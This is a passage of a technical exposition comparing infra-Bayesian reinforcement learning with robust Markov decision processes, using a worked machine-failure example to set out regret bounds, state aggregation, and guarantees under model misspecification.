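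When several hypotheses are true, the learner is compared with the one that has the best guarantee. Suppose the residents visit both the beach and the cinema, so that the best true hypothesis guarantees a total wait of at most 400 over 1,000 days. If drivers wait for a total of 460, the learner's regret is 60 against this hypothesis and −290 against the hypothesis that fixes only the crossing traffic, which guarantees at most 750. Appel and Kosoy conclude that a learner with low regret on the whole class earns an average reward comparable to, or better than, the highest guarantee of any true hypothesis. The learner therefore benefits when nature is less hostile than the vaguer hypotheses allow.

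The learner doesn't have to discover which hypothesis is true. If residents have always gone to the beach, the city cannot tell whether they would ever choose the cinema. Kosoy and Pathak note that this is harmless, because the learner doesn't need to know about choices that nature never makes. If the residents start going to the cinema, the city may lose some reward before it adjusts, but that loss counts towards the regret, which the bound limits.

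Some classes of partial hypotheses are still unlearnable. An ordinary environment is a partial hypothesis whose set has one member, so a class may contain Hutter's pair of worlds, in which a wrong first move leads to hell forever. Without restarts, an infra-Bayesian learner has no better chance than a Bayesian one of safely finding the right first move.

### The prior over hypotheses

Infra-Bayesianism as Kosoy first presented it also puts a prior over the hypotheses. Let ζᵢ be the prior weight of hypothesis Mᵢ, and write Mᵢ(π) for the credal set of outcomes that it assigns to policy π. The agent values the policy at

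$$\sum_i \zeta_i \min_{\mu \in M_i(\pi)} \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\text{reward}].$$

The agent takes the worst case within each hypothesis and averages over hypotheses. Suppose the city gives weight 0.8 to the hypothesis that guarantees a wait of 0.40 and weight 0.2 to the one that guarantees 0.75. It then assigns one-minute lights an expected wait of 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.47.

Kosoy explained on AXRP that a single credal set can replace the whole collection. This set contains every prior-weighted average that takes one distribution from each hypothesis's set. It is convex, and its worst case gives the same value of 0.47. The full theory uses hypotheses more general than credal sets, because an agent that updates each distribution in a credal set separately can abandon its own best plan.

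Some readers of the theory found its mixture of averages and worst cases strange. One asked how an agent that believes the complete truth is not among its hypotheses could justify assigning them probabilities, especially if it cannot assign probabilities to the events within a hypothesis.

Kosoy's answer starts from an imaginary prior over complete descriptions of the world, with more weight on simpler ones. Most of these descriptions are too complex for the agent to use, so we replace each with a manageable coarsening that inherits its weight. The weights still add up to 1, and each hypothesis's weight is the probability that the true complete description is among those it replaced. This gives the prior a meaning even though several hypotheses may be true at once. But nobody could carry out the construction in full, so it provides a possible interpretation of the weights but no method for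 setting them.

Her other justification treats the weights as a way to decide how much regret to tolerate. Complex hypotheses are usually harder to learn, so it is reasonable to accept more regret on them by giving them low prior weights. If the weighted average regret is 5, the regret for a hypothesis with weight 0.01 is at most 500. This follows because each hypothesis's regret is measured against the least favourable environment consistent with it, and so cannot be negative. The bound holds whether or not the weights are anyone's real degrees of belief.

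Another reader would have preferred a credal set of priors, with the worst case taken over the hypotheses as well. Kosoy replied that the theory allows this too, and that it includes both the single prior and the plain worst case over hypotheses as special cases. A prior is also optional, and both Appel and Kosoy and Kosoy and Pathak do without one, looking instead for regret bounds that hold for every hypothesis in the class.

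## One environment described both ways: a worked comparison

The condition that makes a partial hypothesis true looks much like the one that makes a robust MDP's floor valid. We can find out whether the two conditions are the same, and whether the same guarantee follows from both, by describing one environment in the terms of each theory. Coarsening produces a model that fits both theories.

### Merging states

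The comparison starts with an ordinary MDP that has too many states to plan with, or whose states the agent cannot tell apart. Coarsening merges groups of detailed states. P(x,a) is the next-state distribution after action a in detailed state x, and c(x) is the merged state containing x.

To find what may happen after action a in a merged state s, first collect the distributions P(x,a) for every x in s. Then add every mixture of them, which gives their convex hull. Finally, within each distribution, add up the probabilities of detailed states that belong to the same merged state. In symbols,

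$$\mathcal{P}(s,a) = c_*\Big(\overline{\mathrm{ch}}\,\{P(x,a) : c(x)=s\}\Big),$$

where the bar and "ch" stand for the closed convex hull and c₊ with a star, written c\_\*, for the adding up.

A detailed model of the pump with worn bearings would have one state for each age of the bearings. Merging all these states into the single state "working" gives the engineers' interval of 0.08 to 0.2.

By construction, the set now contains the true probabilities of the next merged state after every history. Whenever the environment is in a merged state, it is in one of the detailed states inside it, and the set includes that detailed state's distribution. If the history doesn't determine which detailed state it is, the probabilities given the history are a weighted average of the candidates' distributions, and the set contains all such averages because it is a convex hull.

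This is a theorem about the detailed MDP, so it applies to the world only if the detailed MDP describes the world. But an agent can use the merged model without ever writing down the detailed one, as long as the range is right. This is why Kosoy can hope for a class that contains a coarsening of the truth but not the truth itself. The detailed states we merge must also allow the same actions, and they must give the same reward unless the reward has a range of its own.

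The result is a robust MDP. Infra-Bayesians call it a supra-MDP, and define it as an MDP whose transition rule assigns a credal set to each state and action. They say "supra" only because they usually count losses, which makes the worst case a maximum, or supremum. Grand-Clément connects this object with two-player stochastic games, as do Appel and Kosoy.

The match is exact for robust MDPs that have a separate closed, convex set for each state and action, and in which nature may choose again at every step. Outside that family, the two theories match less closely. Suppose nature secretly fixes the pump's daily failure chance at either 0.08 or 0.2 for the whole run. A partial hypothesis can express that the chance stays the same every day, but a supra-MDP with the states "working" and "failed" cannot, because it lets nature change the chance from one day to the next.

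### A machine with two hidden states

This invented example is small enough to solve exactly. A machine earns 1 on every day that it starts in working order. At the end of the day it may fail, and a failed machine never earns anything again. It has two parts, a sound one and a worn one, and uses them on alternate days. It fails with probability 0.1 on a day with the sound part (hidden state x₀) and with probability 0.3 on a day with the worn part (x₁). The operator can see only whether the machine works. The discount factor is 0.9.

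Let v₀ and v₁ be the true values of a machine that is about to use the sound part and the worn part. Each is the day's reward plus the discounted value of surviving into the other state:

$$v_0 = 1 + 0.9 \times 0.9\, v_1, \qquad v_1 = 1 + 0.9 \times 0.7\, v_0.$$

The solution is v₀ = 3.70 and v₁ = 3.33.

Merging x₀ and x₁ leaves the states "working" and "failed", with a failure probability anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3. The worst case is 0.3 every day, so the robust value satisfies V = 1 + 0.63V, which gives

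$$V = \frac{1}{1-0.63} = 2.70.$$

If nature chose 0.1 every day instead, the machine would be worth 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26. Both true values lie between these limits, as they must.

The floor of 2.70 is lower than either true value because it is the value for a machine that uses the worn part every day. The real machine always follows a day on the worn part with a day on the sound one. The merged model does not keep this constraint, and rectangularity lets nature return to x₁ at every visit.

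No single kernel in the uncertainty set reproduces the machine's behavior. Starting on the sound part, the machine survives the first day with probability 0.9 and the first two days with probability 0.63. A constant failure probability of about 0.21 would match the two-day figure, but it would lower the chance of surviving the first day to 0.79. The machine is consistent with the interval only if nature may choose the failure probability in response to the history. This is the reading of containment under which a robust MDP's floor also covers environments with memory.

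Two neighbouring literatures differ on which environments a model includes. *Satisfiability Bounds for ω-Regular Properties in Bounded-Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, a 2022 paper on verifying systems with interval probabilities, calls an MDP "consistent" with a model if its transition probabilities satisfy the model's bounds. Appel and Kosoy use the same word, but here it covers only environments with one fixed kernel, so the alternating machine would not qualify. The main definition in *Average Behaviour in Discrete-Time Imprecise Markov Chains* (2021) admits every process whose next-state probabilities, after any history, lie in the set for the current state. This explicitly includes non-Markovian processes, and the alternating machine qualifies.

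### Earlier work on merged states

Worst-case planning with merged states predates infra-Bayesianism by more than two decades. In *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, Givan, Leach and Dean (1997) defined a family of MDPs by giving a lower and an upper bound on each transition probability and reward. They intended the bounds to express either uncertainty about the parameters or variation among detailed states that a modeller had merged. The journal version, *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (2000), presents the family as an efficiently solvable special case of an existing class, MDPs with imprecise parameters.

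Dean, Givan and Leach worked out the second use in *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes* (1997, online since 2013). They let two detailed states share a block if their rewards, and their probabilities of moving to each block, differ by at most a chosen number ε. Their algorithm starts with large blocks of states that have similar rewards, and splits any block that breaks the rule until none does. In the machine example, the two failure probabilities differ by 0.2. If ε is at least 0.2, x₀ and x₁ can stay together and the floor is 2.70. If ε is smaller, the algorithm separates them and recovers the exact values. The modeller can therefore get a higher floor by accepting a larger model. Finding the smallest permissible partition is computationally hard.

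Dean and colleagues note in a footnote that the original MDP does not generally belong to the family of MDPs that the intervals define, but their Theorem 4 shows that the bounds still apply to it. They apply because, at each step of computing the values, the merged model uses the least favourable distribution in the block while the true model uses the actual one, so the merged estimate can never exceed the true model's. Starting from 0 for every state, the merged model's estimates for the machine are 1, 1.63 and 2.03. The true model's are 1, 1.81 and 2.32 for x₀, and 1, 1.63 and 2.14 for x₁.

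Separate intervals for each probability can guarantee less than the convex hull does. Suppose the machine can also leak. From one hidden state it will next be working, leaking or failed with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and from another with probabilities 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. Let these outcomes be worth 1, 0.5 and 0. Both hidden states then have an expected value of 0.75, and so does every mixture of them. The intervals would also permit probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which have an expected value of 0.70. Containment holds either way, but the hull guarantees 0.75 and the intervals guarantee only 0.70. With only two outcomes, as in the original machine, the hull and the intervals are the same.

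Dean and colleagues tried their method only on toy problems and called the results "of questionable value" as evidence. In *RAAM*, Petrik and Subramanian (2014) returned to the idea using robust MDPs. They observed that earlier work had mainly used uncertainty sets for imprecise models, whereas they wanted to represent the ambiguity created by merging states. In their construction, nature chooses a weight for each detailed state in a block. They defended rectangularity here because the hidden state can be different at each visit to the block.

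A parameter ω limits how far nature may move the weights from a default, measured by the sum of the absolute differences. At ω = 0 the weights are fixed, as in ordinary state aggregation. Equal default weights then give the machine a daily failure probability of 0.2 and a value of 3.57, which is too high if the machine is about to use the worn part. At ω = 2 nature can choose any weights, which gives the full convex hull and lowers the value to 2.70.

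At the intermediate setting ω = 0.5, with equal default weights, nature can put at most three quarters of the weight on x₁. The failure probability then lies between 0.15 and 0.25, and the robust value is 3.08. The machine's real daily failure probability is always 0.1 or 0.3, both outside this range. Yet 3.08 is a valid lower bound on the value of keeping the machine running, since the true value is at least 3.33.

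Petrik and Subramanian prove a lemma that explains this. The robust return of a policy is a lower bound on its true return if the weights that nature may choose include the discounted share of time the policy spends in each detailed state. For the machine, the share of x₁ is 0.45 if it starts on the sound part and 0.61 if it starts on the worn one, both within the permitted range of 0.25 to 0.75. Containment after every history is therefore sufficient for a lower bound but not necessary. But the weaker condition requires different knowledge, namely these shares, which Petrik and Subramanian concede are rarely known in practice.

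They also bounded the loss from merging, relative to the best policy that treats merged states alike. The bound depends on ε, the smallest error possible when one number per block approximates that policy's true values. The loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) with full robustness and at most 4γε/(1 − γ)² with fixed weights. For the machine, the best single number is halfway between 3.70 and 3.33, so ε is 0.18. The robust bound is then 3.68 and the bound for fixed weights is 66. A machine that never failed would earn only 10, so the second bound is no use here.

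In a pendulum-balancing experiment, Petrik and Subramanian added a reward that only a bad policy could collect. Their robust method was more stable than ordinary aggregation as this reward grew. One round of computation took 8.8 milliseconds with full robustness and 8.7 without it.

### The price of planning with the coarse model

Now suppose the operator can choose, at the start of any day, to sell a working machine for 3.0 instead of running it. A robust planner with the interval from 0.1 to 0.3 compares 3.0 with running the machine for one more day and then selling, which is worth 1 + 0.63 × 3 = 2.89 in the worst case. Selling at once is better, so the robust value is 3.0.

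The planner receives exactly the 3.0 it was guaranteed. But a machine that starts on the sound part is worth 3.70 if the operator keeps it running, so the planner has given up 0.70. If the machine starts on the worn part, the planner has given up 0.33.

An infra-Bayesian learner could have the same interval among its hypotheses, together with more specific ones:

| Hypothesis | Best policy | Worst-case value |
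|---|---|---|
| The failure probability is between 0.1 and 0.3 every day | Sell at once | 3.00 |
| It alternates between 0.1 and 0.3, with either first | Keep running | 3.33 |
| It alternates between 0.1 and 0.3, with 0.1 first | Keep running | 3.70 |

All three are true of a machine that starts on the sound part. Now let the operator receive a long series of such machines, one after another. Each machine is one round, in which the learner chooses a policy for the machine's whole life. (Appel and Kosoy assume bounded rewards, so we can stop each run after 50 days, which changes the value of 3.70 by less than a millionth.)

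A learner that always sells has no regret against the first hypothesis, since it receives the guaranteed 3.0 every time. Against the third, its regret grows by 0.70 with every machine. For regret to grow more slowly than the number of machines for every true hypothesis, the learner has to start keeping machines, and its average reward must approach 3.70.

If the more specific hypotheses are false, the learner can fall back on the interval. Suppose the first 1,000 machines alternate as described, but all later ones use the worn part every day. The interval is then the only true hypothesis of the three, and it guarantees 3.0 per machine. A learner that kept the first 1,000 running is 696 ahead of this guarantee. Each later machine it keeps running is worth 2.70, which is 0.30 less than the guarantee, so it could keep more than 2,300 of them before its total fell behind. That gives it plenty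 of time to notice the change.

A robust planner could also earn 3.70. The operator can count days, so a modeller could add "odd day" and "even day" to the states and give the planner the third hypothesis as its model. A robust MDP can therefore represent this hypothesis, and the difference is that the modeller must choose one model before play begins. If the modeller chose the alternating model but the machines used the worn part every day, the planner would keep every machine and earn 2.70 instead of selling each one for 3.0.

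### Putting every hypothesis into one set

The planner can avoid that mistake by pooling all the learner's hypotheses in one uncertainty set and planning against that set. The learner's assumption that some hypothesis in its class ℋ is true then appears to be the same as the planner's assumption that the environment is somewhere in the pooled set.

To compare the resulting guarantees, let w(π, M) be the worst-case value of policy π over the environments that are consistent with hypothesis M. Planning against the pool guarantees

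$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{M \in \mathcal{H}}\ w(\pi, M).$$

If M\* is the true hypothesis, or the one with the best guarantee when several are true, a learner whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds will in the long run average at least

$$\max_{\pi}\ w(\pi, M^*).$$

The second quantity is always at least as large as the first. Any policy the pooled planner chooses has a worst-case value under M\* at least as high as its minimum over all the hypotheses, and the best policy for M\* does at least as well under M\*. The two quantities are equal only if some policy that is best for the pool has the same worst-case value under M\* as over all the hypotheses, and no other policy has a higher worst-case value under M\*.

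They differ in the following version of the machine example. Let ℋ contain two hypotheses. Under the first, the failure probability alternates between 0.1 and 0.3, starting with 0.1. Under the second, it is 0.5 every day. The operator can still sell for 3.0.

| Policy | Alternating 0.1 and 0.3 | Always 0.5 | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell at once | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Run for one day, then sell | 3.43 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
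| Keep running | 3.70 | 1.82 | 1.82 |

Selling at once is the best policy for the pool, because any policy that might run the machine on the first day has an expected reward below 3.0 under the second hypothesis. So the pooled planner sells every machine and earns 3.0 whichever hypothesis is true. In the long run, a successful learner averages about 3.70 if the first hypothesis is true and about 3.0 if the second is.

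The planner and the learner rely on exactly the same assumption if the pool contains just the environments consistent with one hypothesis or the other. In practice a planner would probably make the pool rectangular, which adds environments that follow the first hypothesis on some days and the second on others. The planner's floor then covers these mixed environments too, although neither of the learner's hypotheses is true of them. Adding them doesn't lower the floor in this example, which is still 3.0.

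A similar difference arises when the machine changes between runs. The planner's floor holds for each machine separately, so it still holds if one machine alternates and the next fails with probability 0.5. The learner's hypotheses, as Appel and Kosoy define them, must hold in every round, so a mixed series of machines would make both hypotheses false.

The learner can remove this disadvantage by adding the pool to ℋ as a third, vaguer hypothesis. Whenever the planner's set contains the environment, the learner then has a true hypothesis that guarantees 3.0. If one of the original hypotheses is also true, the learner can still expect the better of the two guarantees. Both methods now make the same containment assumption and differ only in how they use it. The robust planner can count on the value of one policy chosen for the whole set, while the learner can count on the value of a policy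 chosen for the part of the set that turns out to contain the environment, minus the reward lost while finding that policy.

### What the learner needs in return

That cost is easy to work out for a simple rule if one of the two original hypotheses is true throughout. The operator keeps the first 50 machines running and counts how many fail on their first day. The expected number is 5 if the machines alternate and 25 if the failure probability is always 0.5. The operator keeps all later machines if fewer than 15 fail, and otherwise sells them. The probability that this rule leads to the wrong conclusion is less than 1 in 10,000 in the first case and about 1 in 770 in the second.

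If the machines alternate, the trial costs nothing, because keeping them running is the right policy anyway. If the failure probability is always 0.5, each of the 50 trial machines earns 1.82 instead of 3.0, a total loss of 59. The operator still averages 2.94 per machine over 1,000 machines, but only 2.41 over 100. A planner that sold every machine would have averaged 3.0.

The rule also depends on how definite the hypotheses are. A fixed trial of 50 machines always leaves a small chance of a wrong conclusion, so the trial would have to lengthen slowly as the series grew. Once the pool is among the hypotheses, nature may also behave like the alternating machine for 50 rounds and then switch to a failure probability of 0.5. The operator would then keep all the later machines at 1.82 each. To handle this, a learner must go on checking its rewards for as long as it plays, and how fast its regret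 grows then depends on the class of hypotheses.

Above all, the learner needs more machines to arrive after the first ones fail. If the first failure closed the plant for good, the operator could not find out which hypothesis was true without risking all later income. If there is only one machine to decide about, no agent can guarantee more than 3.0 under both hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian that wanted a guarantee for that decision would have to sell, like the robust planner.

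## What survives when the real environment lies outside every set

A robust policy's performance floor depends on containment, so it may fail when the real probabilities lie outside the set. To see by how much, we can make the machine with two hidden states worse than its operator believes. The sound part still fails with probability 0.1, but the worn part now fails with probability 0.5. The operator still plans with the interval from 0.1 to 0.3, and has no option to sell. The true values satisfy

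$$v_0 = 1 + 0.81\,v_1, \qquad v_1 = 1 + 0.45\,v_0,$$

so v₀ = 2.85 and v₁ = 2.28.

The floor computed from the interval is 2.70. A machine about to use the worn part falls 0.42 short of it. A machine that starts on the sound part still exceeds the floor, although its failure probability is outside the interval every second day. If the operator widens the interval to 0.1–0.5, the floor drops to 1/(1 − 0.45) = 1.82, and both machines stay above it.

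### How far the value can fall

Suppose that, after every history, the real next-state distribution is within total variation distance ε of some distribution in 𝒫(s,a). Let V be the policy's robust value in each state, and let span(V) be the difference between its largest and smallest values. Moving a fraction ε of the probability from the best state to the worst lowers the expected value of the next state by at most ε · span(V). After discounting, one step therefore costs at most γε · span(V) more than the planner allowed for. The same can happen at every later step, so the largest possible shortfall D satisfies D ≤ γε · span(V) + γD, which gives

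$$D \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{span}(V)}{1-\gamma}.$$

In the altered example, V is 2.70 for a working machine and 0 for a failed one, and the real failure probability of 0.5 is 0.2 outside the interval. The bound on the shortfall is 0.9 × 0.2 × 2.70/0.1 = 4.86, more than eleven times the actual shortfall of 0.42. The bound is also useless here, because the floor was 2.70 and a machine can't earn less than zero, so the shortfall can't exceed 2.70 anyway.

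The bound is loose because it allows for a full error every day, forever. The real machine's failure probability exceeds the planner's only on days when it runs on the worn part, and the machine stops running once it fails. If we weight each day by its discount and by the chance that the machine is still working, a machine that starts on the worn part spends 1.574 days on that part and 0.708 days on the sound part, where it does better than the planner assumed by the same margin. One day's error changes the value by 0.9 × 0.2 × 2.70 = 0.486, so the shortfall is 0.486 × (1.574 − 0.708) = 0.42.

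Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, find the same fault in a standard result that compares one policy's value in two MDPs. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the transition probabilities differ by at most ε in total variation, the simulation lemma allows the values to differ by γε/(1 − γ)². With the numbers above that is 18, although no policy can earn more than 10. The usual proof adds a fresh error of ε at each step, until the two processes seem to have diverged by more than the whole of the probability. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the two state distributions overlap. At least a fraction 1 − ε of the overlap survives each step, which leads to the bound

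$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

This bound comes to 6.43. No smaller bound is possible without further assumptions, because a machine that never fails is worth 10 and one that fails with probability 0.2 every day is worth 3.57, a difference of exactly 6.43.

The old lemma is the linear approximation to the new bound, so it's accurate when errors are very small. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr as showing that the usual dependence on horizon and error is tight. It is tight only for small errors, and Lobel and Parr wrote their paper to improve on the lemma for large ones.

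The bound of 4.86 is lower than both because it uses the machine's own range of values, 2.70, instead of the maximum of 10. A planner who knows ε can usually get a tighter bound by adding every distribution within ε to the set and recomputing the robust value. Widening the interval to 0.5 did this for the machine and limits the shortfall to at most 2.70 − 1.82 = 0.88. The formula is more useful for seeing how the loss grows with the error, or when the planner can't repeat the computation.

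### What the set has to get right

The perturbation bound treats all errors alike, but for the machine only underestimating the failure probability does harm. A machine that fails with probability 0.05 every day is outside the interval from 0.1 to 0.3, yet it is worth 6.90, which is above the floor of 2.70. The operator could replace the interval with the single number 0.3 and keep the same floor, which would hold for every machine whose daily failure probability never exceeds 0.3.

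Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, give a general condition of this kind. Let V̂ be the robust value function of a policy π, and let P° be the real kernel. The floor holds in every state if

$$\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\hat V(s') \;\le\; \sum_{s'} P^{\circ}_{s,a}(s')\,\hat V(s')$$

for every state s and the action a that π takes there. Each set needs only one member that is at least as bad as the truth for this particular value function. Containment ensures the inequality for all value functions at once, and so for all policies, which is more than a planner needs for the one policy it will use.

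Even this weaker condition isn't necessary. The altered machine violates it whenever the worn part is in use, but a machine that starts on the sound part still earns more than 2.70, because its earnings on good days make up for the bad ones.

Since the real kernel is unknown, Petrik and Russell work with a posterior distribution over it. For a value function v, they find the largest number g such that the real expected value of v is at least g with the required posterior probability. They prove that a set is safe for v at that confidence level exactly when it includes at least one distribution whose expected value of v is g or less. A set can therefore be safe for v without containing the real distribution.

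V̂ depends on the set, but the set has to be safe for V̂, so Petrik and Russell's algorithm builds the set iteratively. It starts from one candidate value function, builds a small set that is safe for it, and solves the robust MDP. It then adds the resulting value function to the candidates, rebuilds the set to be safe for all of them, and repeats until the set is safe for its own solution. Because this process may never stop, they suggest using Bayesian confidence regions for any states and actions where the set is still not safe.

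One test of the sets used a single action leading to one of five states, with values from 1 to 5. Over 200 simulated datasets, with a target confidence of 95%, the lower bounds from ordinary confidence regions were never too high. The lower bounds from the new sets were too high about 5% of the time, as intended, and were closer to the true values. On RiverSwim and a model of population control, the new sets never gave a lower bound that was too high, so they were still more cautious than they had to be.

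So the uncertainty set doesn't need to contain the real kernel, but the planner needs some other reason to trust the inequality. Here that reason is the posterior, so the method still relies on a prior that doesn't rule out the truth. If the operator's prior rules out failure probabilities above 0.3 and the true value is 0.5, no amount of data will correct the posterior, and g will be too high.

### Sets that have to stretch

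A planner who doubts the set can enlarge it and accept a lower guaranteed return. Roy, Xu and Pokutta (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch*, calculate the loss from an enlargement that their method requires. Their agent learns from a simulator whose probabilities it never sees. It knows the shape of the region to draw around them, such as a ball of a certain radius, but not the centre. The ball may include impossible "distributions" with negative probabilities, which the agent can't remove without knowing the centre. It therefore plans with the whole ball as a proxy.

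Let β be the greatest L1 distance from any point of the proxy region to the nearest point of the proper one. Roy and colleagues prove that their robust version of Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from samples, converges to values with a relative error of at most

$$\frac{\gamma\beta}{1-\gamma(1+\beta)},$$

provided that γ(1 + β) is below 1. With γ = 0.9, a β of 0.01 allows an error of 10%, a β of 0.05 allows 82%, and above 0.11 there is no guarantee. With γ = 0.99, the limit on β is about 0.01. By comparison, they show that ordinary Q-learning on the simulator can miss the robust values by as much as the largest robust value itself.

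The proxy can allow probabilities below 0 or above 1, which can distort the values it gives. Suppose a simulated machine fails with probability 0.28 a day, and the region allows any probability to move by 0.02. The proper robust value is again 2.70. In the simulator a failed machine always stays failed, so the proxy lets it stay failed with probability 1.02 and return to work with probability −0.02. Solving the equations with these numbers gives a failed machine a value of −0.51, although no reward is negative, and lowers the value of a working one to 2.33. Here β is 0.04, and the theorem's bound on the error is 1.52.

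These errors are conservative because the proxy includes the whole proper region, so its floor still holds for any environment inside that region. β is zero if the simulator's probabilities are all far enough from 0 and 1, but many environments have transitions with probability 0.

Wang and Zou object that the condition on γ rules out discount factors close to 1, which practitioners often want. They also say the proxy set is no longer centred on the simulator, but this seems to be a misreading. Roy and colleagues keep the simulator's probabilities at the centre and drop only the requirement that probabilities be between 0 and 1. Wang and Zou's own set, which mixes the simulator's distribution with an arbitrary one, contains only valid probability distributions and needs no condition on γ.

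Enlarging the set to include the real environment has a bigger downside when the model at the set's centre is wrong. *Decision Making under Model Misspecification* (Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas, 2025) studies this problem for single decisions, where a planner fits a model to data and guards against all distributions near the fitted one. If no model in the family matches the real distribution, even the best fit may be far from it. A set large enough to include the real distribution then also includes many others that are unlikely to occur and may be much worse for the planner.

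In one of their examples, 20% of the observations are outliers that don't come from the real distribution, and they pull an ordinary Bayesian fit towards them. Measured by expected Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution stands in for another, the real distribution is 0.42 from the fit, while a "pathological" distribution whose mean is too high is only 0.17 from it. Any set of all distributions within a given distance of the fit must therefore include the pathological one if it includes the real one.

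Dellaporta and colleagues change both the centre of the set and the measure of distance. They put a prior directly on the real distribution, without assuming that it belongs to the model family, and look for the model closest to each distribution drawn from the posterior. They measure distance by the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the averages of a chosen family of functions and is less sensitive to outliers. The real distribution is then at a distance of 0.55 and the pathological one at 0.65, so a set can include the first without the second. The margin is narrow, but they also report better results than competing methods on inventory and portfolio problems. Their method makes containment easier to achieve, but their guarantee is still that the set contains the real distribution with a given probability.

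### When every informative hypothesis is false

Suppose an infra-Bayesian learner receives a series of the altered machines and has only false hypotheses: that the failure probability stays between 0.1 and 0.3, or that it alternates between those two numbers. Appel and Kosoy define regret against a hypothesis only for environments consistent with it, so a bound on that regret doesn't apply to these machines. Their algorithm also discards a hypothesis when the accumulated distance between it and the learner's estimates passes a limit. They prove that the algorithm is unlikely to discard a true hypothesis, but the theorem doesn't cover a learner without one, which may discard all its hypotheses.

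The trivial hypothesis, if the designer adds it, is still true, but it allows every machine to fail on its first day and so guarantees a reward of only 1 per machine. The operator would get that much from any working machine without learning anything, so the regret bound, though it still holds, doesn't help the operator decide what to do.

The trivial hypothesis is more useful when there is a safe action. Suppose the operator can sell each machine on arrival for 2.50, and every machine starts on the worn part. A robust planner with the interval from 0.1 to 0.3 expects at least 2.70 from running a machine, so it keeps them all and earns 2.28 on each, and it will continue to do so until somebody changes the set. A learner with low regret against the trivial hypothesis must average close to 2.50 in the long run, because selling earns that much whatever the machines do. The trivial hypothesis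 therefore protects the learner from its false hypotheses, but it guarantees only the value of the safe action.

### Fattened hypotheses and their cost

Just as a planner can widen an uncertainty set, a learner can widen its hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy do this in the proof of their Proposition 5, using the Hellinger distance

$$D_H(\mu,\nu) = \sqrt{1-\sum_o \sqrt{\mu(o)\,\nu(o)}}.$$

The fattened version of a hypothesis N permits, after each action a, every distribution within distance ε of some member of N(a). Fattening the interval [0.1, 0.3] until it includes 0.5 requires ε = 0.145, which gives [0.013, 0.5]. The floor is again 1.82. A claim of certainty needs more fattening than other claims to cover the same change in probability. Extending a failure probability of 0 to 0.02 requires ε = 0.10, whereas extending 0.30 to 0.32 requires only 0.015.

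Appel and Kosoy introduced fattening to handle infinite hypothesis classes, not false hypotheses. Their estimation method needs a finite list, so they choose one such that every hypothesis in the class is within ε of some hypothesis on the list. If M is true and N is a hypothesis on the list within ε of M, then the fattened N is also true, so the learner can work with the fattened list.

The cost appears in the bound on the learner's estimation error, the squared Hellinger distance between its estimates and the true hypothesis, summed over T rounds. For a finite class of |ℋ| hypotheses this is at most ln(2|ℋ|/δ), with probability at least 1 − δ. For an infinite class covered by 𝒩(ε) hypotheses, the bound is

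$$2\ln\frac{2\,\mathcal{N}(\varepsilon)}{\delta} + 8T\varepsilon^2.$$

The last term arises because a distribution permitted by the fattened N may be up to ε away from N, which may be up to another ε away from M. The total distance is at most 2ε, so its square is at most 4ε². Splitting the error into two parts introduces a factor of 2, which gives at most 8ε² per round.

With 10,000 rounds and ε = 0.01, the extra term is 8. The designer can make ε smaller as the number of rounds, T, grows, so that for many classes the whole bound grows only like log T. This works because the infinite class contains an exactly true hypothesis. If the nearest hypothesis is instead at least 0.145 away from the truth, ε can't go below 0.145, so the extra term is about 1,700 for 10,000 rounds and grows in proportion to T.

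Fattening can make a false hypothesis true, so the designer could instead treat the fattened hypotheses as the class to be learned. The 8Tε² term then disappears, but the benchmark is lower. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, fattening lowers the guaranteed reward by at most √2·ε per round, since the total variation distance is at most √2 times the Hellinger distance. Over T rounds this is another loss proportional to T, but in the guaranteed reward instead of the regret.

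### Models that fail only in places

Appel and Kosoy criticize regret bounds with an added error term because the model typically has to be accurate in every state. This criticism applies less to the floor of a single policy. The perturbation bound for the machine requires the model to be accurate only after histories that the chosen policy can produce. To compare that policy with the best one, we also need accuracy along the best policy's histories, and Lobel and Parr bound the loss relative to the best policy by adding the two policies' errors. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the simulation lemma that measures the model's error under the policy that collected the data and adds a penalty for how far the new policy departs from it. A learner that must explore many policies has more trouble, because it can't restrict itself in advance to places where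 the model is accurate.

Fattening alone does not avoid the criticism, because it uses the same ε for every action. When an action is a policy for a whole episode, an error in a state matters only in proportion to how likely the policy is to reach that state, so errors in nearly unreachable states are harmless. But ε has to be large enough for every policy, including those that go straight to the region where the model fails.

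Suppose the machine has an overdrive setting that earns 1.5 a day, and the operator's estimate of its failure probability could be wrong by 0.9. If we allow an error of 0.9 for both settings, the machine might fail on the first day even in normal running, and the best guarantee drops from 2.70 to the 1.5 earned by one day of overdrive. If we instead keep the interval from 0.1 to 0.3 for normal running and allow any failure probability for overdrive, the guarantee stays at 2.70 because the operator can leave overdrive off.

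A partial hypothesis can be vague in this selective way, and so can a robust MDP with a separate set for each state and action. Both require the designer to know where the model is unreliable. An infra-Bayesian designer who doesn't know can include several hypotheses, each vague about a different region, and needs only one of them to be true. Doubling the number of hypotheses in a finite class adds ln 2, about 0.69, to the bound on estimation error, though acting well may be harder with a larger class.

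## Regret bounds when the data come from a fixed nominal environment

Most regret theorems for robust MDPs assume that a learner starts without a model, collects data by acting in one environment, and then has its policy deployed in another. The survey *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the aim as a policy that still performs well when the deployed environment deviates from the nominal one used for training. Researchers call this distributionally robust reinforcement learning, and add "online" when the learner can get data only by acting.

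During training, often in a simulator, every transition follows one fixed transition kernel P\*, called the nominal kernel, which the learner doesn't know. The uncertainty set is a ball around P\* for each state and action, and the designer supplies the distance measure and the radius σ. Nature chooses from this set only when we evaluate the policy.

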